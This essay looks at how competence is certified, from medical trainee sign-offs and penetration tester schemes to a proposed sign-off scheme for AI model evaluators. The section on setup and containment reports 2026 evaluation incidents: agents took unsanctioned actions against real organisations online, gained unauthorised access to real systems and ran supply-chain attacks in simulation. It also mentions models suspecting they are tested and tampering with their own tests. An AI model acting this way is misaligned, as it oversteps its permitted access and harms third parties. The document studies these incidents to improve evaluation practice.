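A supervisor can recognize that a trainee isn't competent and still sign off. Medical educators call this "failure to fail". Rekman and colleagues give several reasons for it. A low score can require more written justification and could lead to legal action. The supervisor may want to stay on good terms with the trainee, and the hospital may have no extra training to offer someone who fails. As a result, most trainees receive "above average" scores, including some who don't deserve them.

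For *Failure to fail*, Dudek, Marks and Regehr (2005) interviewed clinical supervisors, who thought they could recognise poor performance and whose main difficulty was reporting it. They hadn't kept notes or didn't know what to write down, and they expected the trainee to appeal. An employer can fix some of this by asking supervisors for short notes on every trainee from the first week, so that a supervisor who refuses to sign has evidence to support the decision.

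The wording of the question helps a little here too. "You aren't ready to do this alone yet" is easier to say than "you are below average", and trainee surgeons in Ottawa were comfortable with low scores when the scale measured independence. In the study by Weller and colleagues, the new scale also overcame the leniency of the old one. But a supervisor who is short of staff still has a motive to pass people, because signing gains them a colleague.

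### What leniency does to a certificate

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a sign-off and 800 of them are competent. If an assessor passes 95% of the competent candidates and half of the others, the assessor signs off 760 competent people and 100 who aren't. About 12% of those signed off are therefore not competent.

An employer could require each candidate to satisfy two assessors. Each assessor passes 95% of competent candidates, so if they judge independently, 90.25% of competent candidates satisfy both, compared with only a quarter of those who aren't competent.

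| Result for 1,000 candidates | One assessor | Two independent assessors | Second assessor knows the first one's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and signed off | 760 | 722 | 745 |
| Not competent but signed off | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Competent but refused | 40 | 78 | 55 |
| Share of sign-offs that are wrong | 11.6% | 6.5% | 9.7% |

The second assessor nearly halves the share of bad sign-offs, to about 6%, but nearly doubles the number of competent people who are refused. That may be a good trade for reactor operators, but it is a worse one for an occupation that already has too few people, unless refused candidates can try again soon.

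The last column assumes that the second assessor hears that a colleague has already passed the candidate, and so passes 98% of the remaining competent candidates and 80% of the remaining candidates who are not competent. This removes most of the benefit of a second assessment. If the second assessor copies the first, the result is the same as with one assessor, but the certificate looks more convincing because it has two signatures.

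Two assessors may not be independent even if they never speak to each other. If both watch the candidate do the same easy task, both will pass someone who would struggle with a hard one. It is better for them to watch different tasks on different days and write down their verdicts before they talk.

The result also depends heavily on how many of the applicants are competent. If only half of the 1,000 candidates were competent, the same single assessor would pass 475 people who were competent and 250 who were not, so about a third of the sign-offs would be wrong. This risk is greater in new occupations than in old ones, because they have fewer schools and earlier jobs to filter out weak candidates.

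### When the record is false

All these calculations assume that candidates did the work themselves. In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared the answers to a monthly proficiency test, some of them by text message. Investigators found the cheating while looking into drug use. Around 90 officers had cheated or known about it, and nine commanders lost their posts.

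Officers needed 90% to pass, but many believed they needed 100% to be promoted. Commanders had used a test of minimum competence to rank people, which gave even officers who could have passed honestly a reason to cheat. It also made the scores useless, because commanders couldn't tell who needed help when nearly everyone had a perfect score. The Air Force later marked the test only as pass or fail.

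A few weeks after the Air Force's announcement, the Navy disclosed cheating among instructors at its nuclear training site in Charleston, South Carolina. They had shared answers to a written exam that qualified them to supervise a watch on a training reactor. The Navy found that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years, and it expelled at least 34 sailors. The Navy had learned of the cheating only because a sailor reported being offered the answers.

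The Navy's case is more worrying for a system of sign-offs, because these instructors trained and assessed other sailors. A false qualification at that level casts doubt on every signature the person has given since. An outside examiner who asked a few of the instructors new questions might have found the false qualifications much sooner. Measuring agreement between assessors or checking that the paperwork was complete wouldn't have revealed them.

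### Does a sign-off predict later performance?

The closest thing to an answer comes from research on hiring. Shen and colleagues reproduce a well-known table by Schmidt and Hunter (1998) of how strongly different kinds of evidence about applicants correlate with later job performance, where a correlation of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Evidence about the applicant | Correlation with later performance |
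|---|---|
| Work sample test | 0.54 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 |
| Trial period in the job | 0.44 |
| Reference checks | 0.26 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 |
| Years of education | 0.10 |

Of the methods for selecting employees, a trial period is the most like a supervisor's sign-off, because the employer watches somebody do the job before deciding whether to keep them. Trial periods predict job performance fairly well, and much better than years of experience or education, which the European code for model evaluators relies on. References predict it less well than trial periods, even though they also come from people who have seen the applicant work, perhaps because former employers have little reason to be frank.

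These figures are probably too high. They include a correction for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, and without it the figure for the trial period drops to 0.32. Later researchers have argued that other corrections used in the table were also too generous. The evidence is somewhat circular too, because "later performance" usually means another supervisor's rating. If supervisors all like confident people, a confident trainee will get a sign-off and then good ratings, regardless of the quality of their work.

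Medicine has better outcomes to measure, such as whether patients die. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) followed newly trained American hospital doctors. Patients of doctors with high exam scores were less likely to die or return to hospital soon afterwards. The ratings from the doctors' training programmes had no clear link with these outcomes. Several of the researchers worked for the board that runs the exam, but the finding still casts doubt on the assumption that months of observation must be better than a written test. The programmes may have rated nearly everyone as good enough, which would make the ratings little use for telling doctors apart.

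Supervisors' specific complaints seem more informative than their general approval. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared doctors whom state boards had disciplined with similar doctors who had clean records. The disciplined doctors were considerably more likely to have had unprofessional behaviour noted in their medical school files. Since boards discipline few doctors, most students with such a note will never be disciplined, so the note is a reason to watch someone more closely rather than reject them.

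An employer could check how reliable its supervisors' sign-offs are by recording who signed for whom and looking a year later at whose work had needed correction. This would show which supervisors sign too easily. Supervisors who are too strict would be harder to identify, because the people they refuse don't get to do the job, so nobody learns how well they would have done it.

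## How are security testers certified when attacks keep changing?

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission and report how they did it, so that the owner can fix the weaknesses before a criminal uses them. Theirs is the established occupation closest to model evaluation, because they look for behaviour that the builders didn't intend, the organisation under test usually pays them, and their methods go out of date.

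Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a penetration testing scheme called CHECK for government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure. It approves the companies that do this work and sets requirements for their staff. Anyone can commission a penetration test, as the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* explains. CHECK isn't a licence for the whole occupation, because a tester with no professional title can still work for private clients.

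### Who does what in a CHECK test

The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) describes four roles.

| Role | Responsible for | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Service Owner | The company's CHECK service as a whole | No testing title |
| Technical Lead | Technical quality, reports and staff training | No testing title, though normally an experienced tester |
| Team Leader | Leading tests | A "Principal" title or higher, government security clearance and a satisfactory record with customers |
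| Team Member | Helping with tests | A "Practitioner" title and security clearance |

Each test has a named Primary Team Leader, who must be qualified in the relevant kind of testing and stay reachable throughout. This person is responsible for the team's conduct and signs the report, even if another team leader wrote it. The lead auditor under the Illinois Act also signs, but the Act states no qualification for that role.

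The NCSC can check the work that was signed off. Every company's contracts must allow it to give the NCSC a copy of the report, and Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* warns testers to expect frequent, detailed reviews. A company that wants to join must also submit two recent reports by its proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*. These reports are real samples of the person's work, but they show only what the testers found, so a report on a secure system may look much like one by a tester who missed every flaw.

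CHECK can't remove the customer's influence over a test, so it requires the testing company to record it. If a customer asks for a test that won't reveal how vulnerable its system is, the company must explain this and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the report must record the advice and the customer's decision. The report must also list any other customer restrictions that affected the testing. Model evaluators could adopt this rule without waiting to be certified.

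### From exams to professional titles

Testers used to qualify for CHECK by passing an NCSC-approved exam from one of two certification bodies, CREST or The Cyber Scheme. In November 2024 the NCSC replaced "approved exams" in its standard with titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Team leaders had until 31 March 2025 to get a title. Team members already on the NCSC's register in early December 2024 had until 31 March 2026, but new members needed a title before they could join.

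The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* divides the application for a title into Part A, which is still a technical exam, and Parts B to E, which cover "soft skills". For Parts B to E, the candidate either is interviewed by other professionals or supplies an independent written attestation. Most of the interviewers come from the industry and hold a title in the same specialism.

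Testers need some so-called soft skills to do their job well. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023) requires a Principal to be able to judge whether a finding is serious enough to report to the client immediately, or whether it can wait until the end of the day or the final report. Suppose a tester discovers that anyone on the internet can read a hospital's patient records. The tester would get full marks in an exam for finding the flaw, but would have done the job badly by leaving it for a report three weeks later. A Chartered professional, the level above Principal, must also be able to explain findings to a company's board.

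Candidates need thorough knowledge of at least 80% of the competences and acceptable knowledge of the rest. That is reasonable in a broad field, but this kind of judgement might be among the competences a candidate knows less well.

The stated reason for the change is mostly administrative. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* says the NCSC changed its approach because the Council had created titles for security testing. That is not a finding that the exams had let bad testers through. The interviews probably add something, but they have the usual weakness of oral boards, and in a small industry the interviewer may know the candidate or work for a competitor.

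The titles don't expire, which would be a serious flaw if holders needed nothing else. In June 2025 the UK Cyber Security Council's *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (2025) mostly fixed this by requiring holders to keep a valid technical certificate as well, with a three-year renewal cycle. Holders must also continue their professional education to stay on the register. This makes sense because a tester's knowledge of attacks goes out of date much faster than the ability to deal with a client.

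### Breaking into live machines

The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a well-known certificate from the training company OffSec. To earn it, a candidate must break into computers on a network OffSec sets up for the exam. The candidate has 23 hours and 45 minutes, including time to eat and sleep, and is watched by a proctor.

The exam has six machines. Three are standalone and worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for gaining administrator control. The other three form a small corporate network worth 40 points, and the candidate starts there with an ordinary employee's username and password, as if an attacker had already stolen them. The pass mark is 70 out of 100.

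The candidate proves success by retrieving a secret text file from each machine, which leaves little room for dispute. The candidate then has another 24 hours to submit a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack, and loses points for poor documentation.

In a multiple-choice test, by contrast, candidates know from the question that there is something to find. They might pick the right description of a flaw from four options and still never spot that flaw on a machine with hundreds of settings. But a multiple-choice test can cover 100 topics in the time it takes to attack one machine. The OSCP covers only six machines, and its scoring can hide a weakness. A candidate who captures the whole corporate network and gets a first foothold on each of the other three machines passes without taking full control of any of those three.

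The exam also leaves out much of the job. SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025) points out that testers usually work in teams, over weeks, for a client who needs the systems to keep running. They may have to avoid detection, or get permission before trying something that could lock out the client's staff. OSCP candidates work alone and can attack almost as they like. The OSCP is an entry-level certificate for security testers, so it is better evidence that someone is ready to join a team than to lead one.

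### A certificate that expires

For years, the only version of the OSCP was one that never expires. In September 2024, OffSec's *Everything you need to know about the OSCP+* (2024) announced a second version, the OSCP+, which expires after three years. Since 1 November 2024, anyone who passes receives both.

Holders can keep the plus in OSCP+ by passing a recertification exam, passing one of OffSec's more advanced exams, or completing a continuing education programme. OffSec says it requires this because the plus shows up-to-date knowledge in a field that keeps changing. Continuing education is weaker evidence of that knowledge than passing an exam. OffSec also has a commercial interest in expiry, since existing OSCP holders now pay $799 to take the new exam.

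On the same date, OffSec changed the exam itself to assess people more "validly and reliably". It added the stolen-password scenario and abolished bonus points, which had let candidates earn up to 10 points before the exam began.

The first OSCP+ certificates won't expire until November 2027, so it is too early to know how many holders will renew. If employers accept the lifetime OSCP as readily as the OSCP+, holders will have little reason to pay to keep the OSCP+.

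OffSec bans AI chatbots and automatic exploitation tools from the exam because it wants to measure the candidate's own skill. Working testers face fewer restrictions. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reports that 69% of penetration testing providers already use AI. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* that 81% of providers of threat-led tests, which imitate particular attackers, use AI beyond experimentation, though with limited autonomy. CHECK allows automated scanners but doesn't accept heavy reliance on them without enough interpretation of the results.

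CREST has responded by accrediting companies for their use of AI, and ten had qualified by September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. CREST also plans to accredit organisations that test the security of AI systems. This is closer to model evaluation, but the accreditation would cover the company rather than the person running the test.

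### Evaluators in accredited laboratories

Some security testers examine products instead of networks. The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. Typically, a manufacturer pays a laboratory to evaluate its product, and a separate certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Many countries accept each other's certificates, so a careless evaluator in one country can mislead buyers in another.

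ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set competence requirements for these people in the ISO/IEC 19896 series. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), covers Common Criteria evaluators and the reviewers who check their work. Evaluators must know the criteria, the principles of information security and the technology they are evaluating. They also need practical skills, such as designing and running tests. An annex breaks the requirements down by type of technology, since an expert on smart cards may know little about firewalls.

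Ready-made tests exist for many types of product, but evaluators must also devise tests for the particular product. The standard therefore treats their individual competence as key to comparable and repeatable results. Model evaluators likewise have to devise tests when a new model can do something that no existing test covers.

Part 2 of the series covers people who test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. The new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), dropped experience, education and effectiveness as elements of competence. It kept only knowledge and skills, although "tertiary education" remains as a heading under knowledge. The European code for model evaluators does nearly the reverse, counting doctorates and years of work. Dropping the proxies of experience and education is defensible, but dropping effectiveness is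 a greater loss, since it comes closest to whether a person gets results. The same edition has testers keep a log, which could at least help show recent practice.

ISO/IEC 19896 doesn't certify anyone. Common Criteria laboratories are typically accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, which requires them to define the competence each job needs, keep records of training and monitoring, and authorise named people for particular work. Evaluators are therefore qualified largely by their employer, although the accreditation body inspects the laboratory's system and the certification body's reviewers see the evaluations themselves.

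### Leaked answers

In August 2020, internal documents from NCC Group, a large British testing company, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some contained material from CREST's exams. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that the GitHub documents included multiple-choice questions with answers, and that one file promised a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time".

According to Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*, a year-long investigation identified 25 files of concern out of about 400 and traced the breaches to 2012–2014. CREST held NCC Group responsible for its employees' conduct and imposed new requirements on it, but didn't expel it. NCC Group (2021) stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that the company knew of the breaches or that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. The lack of evidence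 isn't very reassuring so many years later, because a candidate who had memorised the answers would look just like one who had studied.

The case also shows how close a certification body can be to the companies whose staff it examines. The chair of CREST's British branch was a director at NCC Group and had to withdraw from the investigation. The panel that considered the investigator's findings came from CREST's executive, which its member companies elect. Those companies need certified staff to win work, so they have a reason to want exams their staff can pass.

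Practical exams leak too. In 2019 somebody published solutions to several OSCP exam machines, reportedly to protest a format that they said had let thousands of people cheat. OffSec had already introduced webcam supervision in 2018, and it regularly changes the machines. SpecterOps describes people who lost their certificates after others stole their exam reports and used them to cheat. A leaked solution becomes useless once OffSec retires the machine, but an examiner may be tempted to reuse a leaked question about networking because it is still a fair question.

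### Do certified testers find more flaws?

Neither the CHECK standard nor OffSec's exam guide contains evidence that certified testers find more flaws than other testers. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to plant flaws in a system, give it to both groups, and count what each group found. They would also have to allow for experience, since people who seek certificates may already be better or more ambitious.

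On real systems, nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. But a company can estimate the number by having two testers work separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first tester found 6 of the second tester's 10 flaws, or 60%. If the first tester finds 60% of all flaws, the 12 they found imply a total of about 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

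Together they found 16 different flaws and missed an estimated four or so. The true number missed is probably higher, because both testers tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. Even so, a certification body that did this regularly would learn more about its certificate than it could from pass rates.

### What is different about models

A penetration tester who captures the secret file proves that a flaw exists. Model evaluators can similarly prove that a model can do something, but developers often want to know that it can't do something dangerous, which no single demonstration can prove. Penetration testers can't prove that a system is secure either, but their clients can still fix the flaws the testers find. When an evaluator finds nothing, the developer may take that as a reason to release the model. An exam that rewards only discoveries would therefore miss a large part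 of the evaluator's job, which is judging how strongly a failure to find a dangerous ability suggests that the model lacks it.

The government can insist on CHECK-approved testers because it is buying tests of its own systems, and a company that loses its approval loses that work. A frontier developer that commissions an evaluation of its own model does not have to choose an approved evaluator.

Three years is a long time for a model evaluator. Many organisations keep old software running, so an attack that a security tester learned in 2023 may still work in 2026. But an evaluator who last tested a model in 2023 would have worked with chatbots that could barely use a computer, and would have little experience of models that work alone for hours or tamper with their own tests.

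## What would sign-off of a model evaluator look like?

A supervisor can sign off on a task only if somebody has written down what the task is and what counts as doing it well. Model evaluators have no agreed list of tasks and standards, but their employers have published enough advice to draft one.

Much of that advice is in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. Its guide draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is an older account by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after their release.

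The Network limited its guide to automatically graded tests. It left out agents that work through long tasks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the interpretation of results. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol involved agents and a lot of interpretation, so the guide alone would leave out much of an evaluator's job. The list below fills some of these gaps, drawing on AISI's work and on what went wrong in several evaluations in 2026. The list follows the nuclear industry's rule that every task should have an observable result.

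| Task | What an assessor should be able to see |
|---|---|
| Set the question | A statement, written before any test runs, of what the evaluator is measuring and which decision depends on it |
| Choose the tests | A reason for each test, and notes from reading some of its items by hand |
| Set up and contain the model | A check of what the model can actually reach, made before the first full run |
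| Elicit the model's ability | A record of every setting tried, with the final test items untouched until the end |
| Validate the grader | A comparison of the grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample |
| Read the transcripts | A count of shortcuts, refusals and broken runs, with examples |
| State the uncertainty | A range around each result, and a claim no wider than the tests support |
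| Refuse to sign | A written refusal or reservation, with reasons |

### Questions and tests

A client might ask whether a model is "dangerous for cybersecurity", which is too vague to test. A competent evaluator would replace it with a question such as "Can the model take over a small company network without human help, starting from one employee's computer?" The evaluator would also write down what this question leaves out, such as whether a security team would have caught the model. An assessor could give a candidate the vague question and see whether they ask what the client plans to do with the answer.

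The question then determines the tests. AISI starts from a particular route to harm, so if the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor score in one area doesn't show that the model is harmless in the others.

The candidate should also be able to reject an unsuitable test. If every leading model scores 97%, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and if the questions have been online for two years, a high score may reflect memorized answers. The Network advises evaluators to read test items themselves where they can. A tired evaluator will skip this dull work, so the assessor should ask to see the candidate's notes on the items.

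### Why setup and containment belong on the list

A model evaluator should sign off on a test's setup rather than leave it to a technician, because several evaluations in 2026 harmed or could have harmed people outside the test.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. AISI had run one challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test more realistic. OpenAI reported another case, in which the security testing company Irregular meant to keep the models offline, but a setup error connected them to the public internet.

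Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in evaluations that one partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration made this false. An evaluator who judges the model's behaviour from a transcript needs to know both what Claude was told and that it was untrue, because attacking a target the model believes is fake is different from attacking one it knows is real.

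In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about less serious cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a sensitive form, and some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

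Disconnecting everything is the safest choice, but it makes the evaluation less realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some scenarios need controlled internet access, and real attackers are online too. In September, AISI instead used language models to simulate the whole scenario for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), so nothing the tested model did could reach a real person. The result then depends partly on how convincing the simulation was. A candidate should be able to choose among these arrangements for a given question and defend the choice.

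A setup error can also spoil a result without hurting anybody. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards off, both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12.

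But a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models had no login details but began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The 12 runs are therefore strong evidence that the model can take over such a network from inside, but much weaker evidence that it can break in from outside. AISI disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately.

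The finished setup needs to be checked even if very good reviewers have reviewed its design. Before the first full run, the evaluator should find out what the model can access from its test environment and compare this with the written plan. Somebody also has to be able to stop the run. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. A candidate who relies on such a tool should know who receives the alert overnight.

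### Getting the model's best, and marking it fairly

Evaluators improve a model's score by changing the prompt, the tools or the time it has to think. If they make these changes while looking at the questions used for the final score, they may choose settings that work well on those questions and few others. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

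It recommends dividing the test items into separate sets. Perhaps two to five are for observing the model's behavior, and around 70–80% are for adjusting the settings. The evaluator doesn't look at the remaining 20–30% until the adjusting is done. Holding items back protects the result but makes it less precise. If a test has 250 items and the evaluator keeps 50 for the end, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a good candidate would know when to depart from them.

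A model sometimes scores below its real ability because the provider is running a compressed version, or one with a shorter memory. Evaluators can catch this by comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores. AISI admits that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything a determined user could get from a model, so an assessor shouldn't expect a candidate to do so either. The candidate should be able to explain what they tried and when they stopped.

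Another language model often marks the answers. This is fast and cheap, but the marks can be consistently wrong, for example by being too high for long answers. The evaluator therefore has people mark a sample and compares the two sets of marks. The sample has to include the difficult answers. Raw agreement can make a grader look more reliable than it is, just as it can for two supervisors who agree mostly because they both pass nearly everyone.

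### Reading transcripts and knowing what they show

A transcript records what the model wrote, which tools it used and what happened. An evaluator reads it to find out whether the model passed by opening a file of solutions, or failed because it misunderstood the instructions. The transcript may also show that the model suspected it was being tested. The Network warns that a model can suspect this without writing it down, so a transcript that shows no suspicion doesn't rule it out.

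Nobody can read every transcript. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any further cases as serious.

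The mistake was in where to look, so reading the original 141,000 more carefully wouldn't have fixed it. An assessor should therefore ask candidates how they know the collection is complete, as well as what they found in it.

Uncertainty is hardest to explain when the model fails. A model that succeeds at a task a fifth of the time will still fail 12 attempts in a row in about 7% of cases, so 12 failures don't confidently rule out that success rate. An attacker who could try that model 10 times would have an 89% chance of at least one success. A candidate who writes "the model cannot do this task" after 12 failures has failed this part of the job. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI noted that more time or different prompting might have changed the result.

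### Refusing to sign

There are some statements an evaluator shouldn't sign, however good their work. AISI wrote in its early account that the science was "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Two years of better tests have probably helped, but a few weeks of testing still can't support the signed assurance of safety that a developer might want.

Lack of time is a more ordinary reason. Irregular's evaluations typically take 48 to 72 hours, far less than the European code's 20 business days, though these evaluations may be smaller. An evaluator with three days can still report what they found and state what they had no time to check, much as CHECK testers do.

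An exam can show whether a candidate recognises a report they shouldn't sign, but not whether they would refuse to sign it when a launch is two days away and the client pays half the firm's income, because refusing in an exam has no consequences. A supervisor who has seen the person delay a real report knows more about this than any examiner could.

### An illustration with planted faults

The following exercise and its numbers are invented. A developer will add stronger safeguards if its new model can find the security flaws in at least half of a set of programs. The candidate receives the test, the model, the transcripts and a draft report of the result, which is 80 of 200 tasks solved, or 40%. She must decide within two days whether to sign the report, using a fixed computing budget and some spare tasks for adjusting settings.

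The assessor has planted three faults:

- The solutions to 40 of the tasks are in a folder that the model could open, and it solved 36 of those tasks.
- The grader rejects any answer that lists more than one flaw, which cost the model 30 correct answers on the other 160 tasks.
- A limit on the length of each attempt stops the model before it can finish the harder tasks.

| What the candidate has corrected | Tasks solved | Score |
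|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Leaked tasks removed | 44 of 160 | 28% |
| Grader repaired as well | 74 of 160 | 46% |
| Tasks rerun with a longer limit as well | 94 of 160 | 59% |

The faults partly offset each other. Removing the leaked tasks makes the model look less capable than it did in the draft report. Repairing the grader as well brings the score to 46%, and a candidate could easily stop there, having found two real problems, and reach the wrong conclusion. With all three faults corrected, the score is 59% (95% confidence interval about 51% to 66%), so the developer needs the stronger safeguards.

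To meet the standard, the candidate must find all three faults and show the evidence for each. She must give a corrected score with its uncertainty and refuse to sign the original report. She must not use the 160 tasks while adjusting the settings. Her final score can differ slightly from the assessor's because a model's results usually vary between runs.

The assessor watches without helping and records how the candidate works, because the candidate could find a fault by luck. The grader wrongly rejected 30 of the 120 answers it marked as failures. A candidate who checks five of the 120 has almost a one-in-four chance of seeing no mistake, but if she checks 20, the chance is well under 1%. So the assessor should give more credit for a sensible sample than for a lucky one. A second assessor can mark the recording later without knowing the first verdict.

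Afterwards the assessor asks her to defend her decisions. For example, the developer might object that its customers will have the same short limit. That is a good argument if the evaluation is about what ordinary customers can do, but a poor one if the worry is that a thief will steal the model and remove the limit. The assessor might also ask what she would do if the developer wanted to delete the paragraph about the grader, and how she would look for a fourth fault.

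If she passes, she may run this kind of test alone, but an experienced evaluator is available for questions and reads her report before it goes out. She may sign reports herself after three real evaluations in which that evaluator finds nothing that would change the conclusion. The sign-off doesn't cover agents with internet access, which need a separate exercise. She loses it if anyone later discovers that one of these kinds of fault changed the conclusion of a report she signed, and she would then have to pass again with new faults.

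The number of faults has to vary, or candidates will learn to stop looking after three. Some candidates should get an evaluation with no faults, because an evaluator who reports problems that don't exist is also expensive. A deeper weakness is that assessors can plant only the faults they already know about. The exercise would show that a candidate can catch known kinds of mistakes, which is worth knowing, but the next Zero Energy error may be of a kind nobody has thought to plant.

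### A shorter example for an AI engineer

Suppose an AI engineer at an online shop has to release an updated customer-service model. The assessor gives him a version that scores better than the old one on average but sometimes sends refunds to the wrong customer. He releases it to 1% of simulated customers. To pass, he must notice the refund errors within an hour, restore the old model, list the affected customers and explain why the problem didn't show up in the average score.

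The assessor notes what the candidate monitors before anything goes wrong, and asks why he chose 1%. A pass lets him release updates to at most 5% of real customers while a senior colleague is on call. The sign-off expires when the shop replaces its release system, because the steps he practised will no longer apply.

This exercise is easier to assess than the evaluator's. An assessor can check whether the refunds went to the right people, and the engineer can undo most of the damage. Training a model from scratch would be harder to test, because a single run can take months and no employer will deliberately ruin one for a test.

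### What a mentor's verdict is worth

Experienced people already judge newcomers to this field, mostly through mentoring. The MATS research programme pairs people entering AI safety with established researchers for about three months. Mentors largely choose their own participants, often after a test task, and some participants continue for another six months or more. AI companies run similar schemes. Anthropic's fellowship, for example, pays people to do research under its staff for several months, and the company hires some of them.

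These mentors meet the person regularly, read their unfinished work and see how they react when an experiment fails. This is close to a trial period in a job, which is one of the better predictors of later performance. A company that hires its own fellow also commits a salary based on its judgement of them.

Outsiders get much less of this information. They see the programme's name on a CV, perhaps a paper, and a reference if they ask for one. The name mainly shows that the person passed a competitive selection, and hardly anyone publicly fails such a programme. The mentor may be a co-author who benefits if the project looks good. Mentors also tend to look for original research ideas, whereas an auditor in Illinois needs to know whether somebody will check the grader as carefully the tenth time as the first, which many brilliant researchers would be bad at.

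At the end of the programme, the mentor could sign for particular tasks, recording, for example, that a participant validated a grader without help in March but needed help to contain an agent in April. A stranger could rely on that more than on "one of the best people I have worked with". Mentors would have to watch those tasks deliberately, and some would resent the paperwork. Programmes that want their participants to find jobs might also worry about recording what each person couldn't do.

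### Who signs for the first assessors?

The first assessor will have no earlier assessor to vouch for them. New professions have often handled this by declaring their founders qualified, which is quick but lets the founders' blind spots become part of the standard.

Planted faults offer a fairer way to choose the first assessors, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. AISI could build a faulty evaluation for METR's staff, and METR could build one for AISI's. Several companies and universities could join in. People who reliably found the faults that other organisations had planted would have a decent claim to become assessors, even though nobody had certified the people who built the exercises. But these organisations share tools, methods and former colleagues, so they may also share mistakes. Bringing in statisticians for the grading and security testers for the containment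 would help. They would know less about language models but would also ease the shortage of assessors.

That shortage could be severe. Suppose 40 people are experienced enough to assess, and 300 candidates apply in a year. If two assessors each spend three days on a candidate, including the questions and the marking, they would need 1,800 days in total, or about eight people working full time. The field's most experienced evaluators would then spend a fifth of their time assessing candidates instead of testing models. Recording the exercise and having the second assessor mark only the parts that decide the result would reduce that time considerably.

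The obvious first assessors have also made some of the mistakes on the list. AISI, which has one of the largest teams in the world, reported both the July incident and the Zero Energy error within five months. That is a poor reason to exclude its staff, because they found and published the problems, and an evaluator with no known errors may not have been checked. Candidates for first assessor could be asked to present a serious error in their own past work, explain how it was found and show what they changed afterwards.

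## What happens when the work changes faster than the certificate?

An evaluator who passes the exercise with planted faults in June may be unfit to sign a report by December, even if she has forgotten nothing, because the models and the ways of testing them have changed. Her certificate can become misleading in four ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### How a certificate goes out of date

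The task list behind the certificate may no longer match the job. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. That is one person's guess, but if it is roughly right, someone certified on chatbots has shown competence in perhaps a fifth of the work of evaluating agents.

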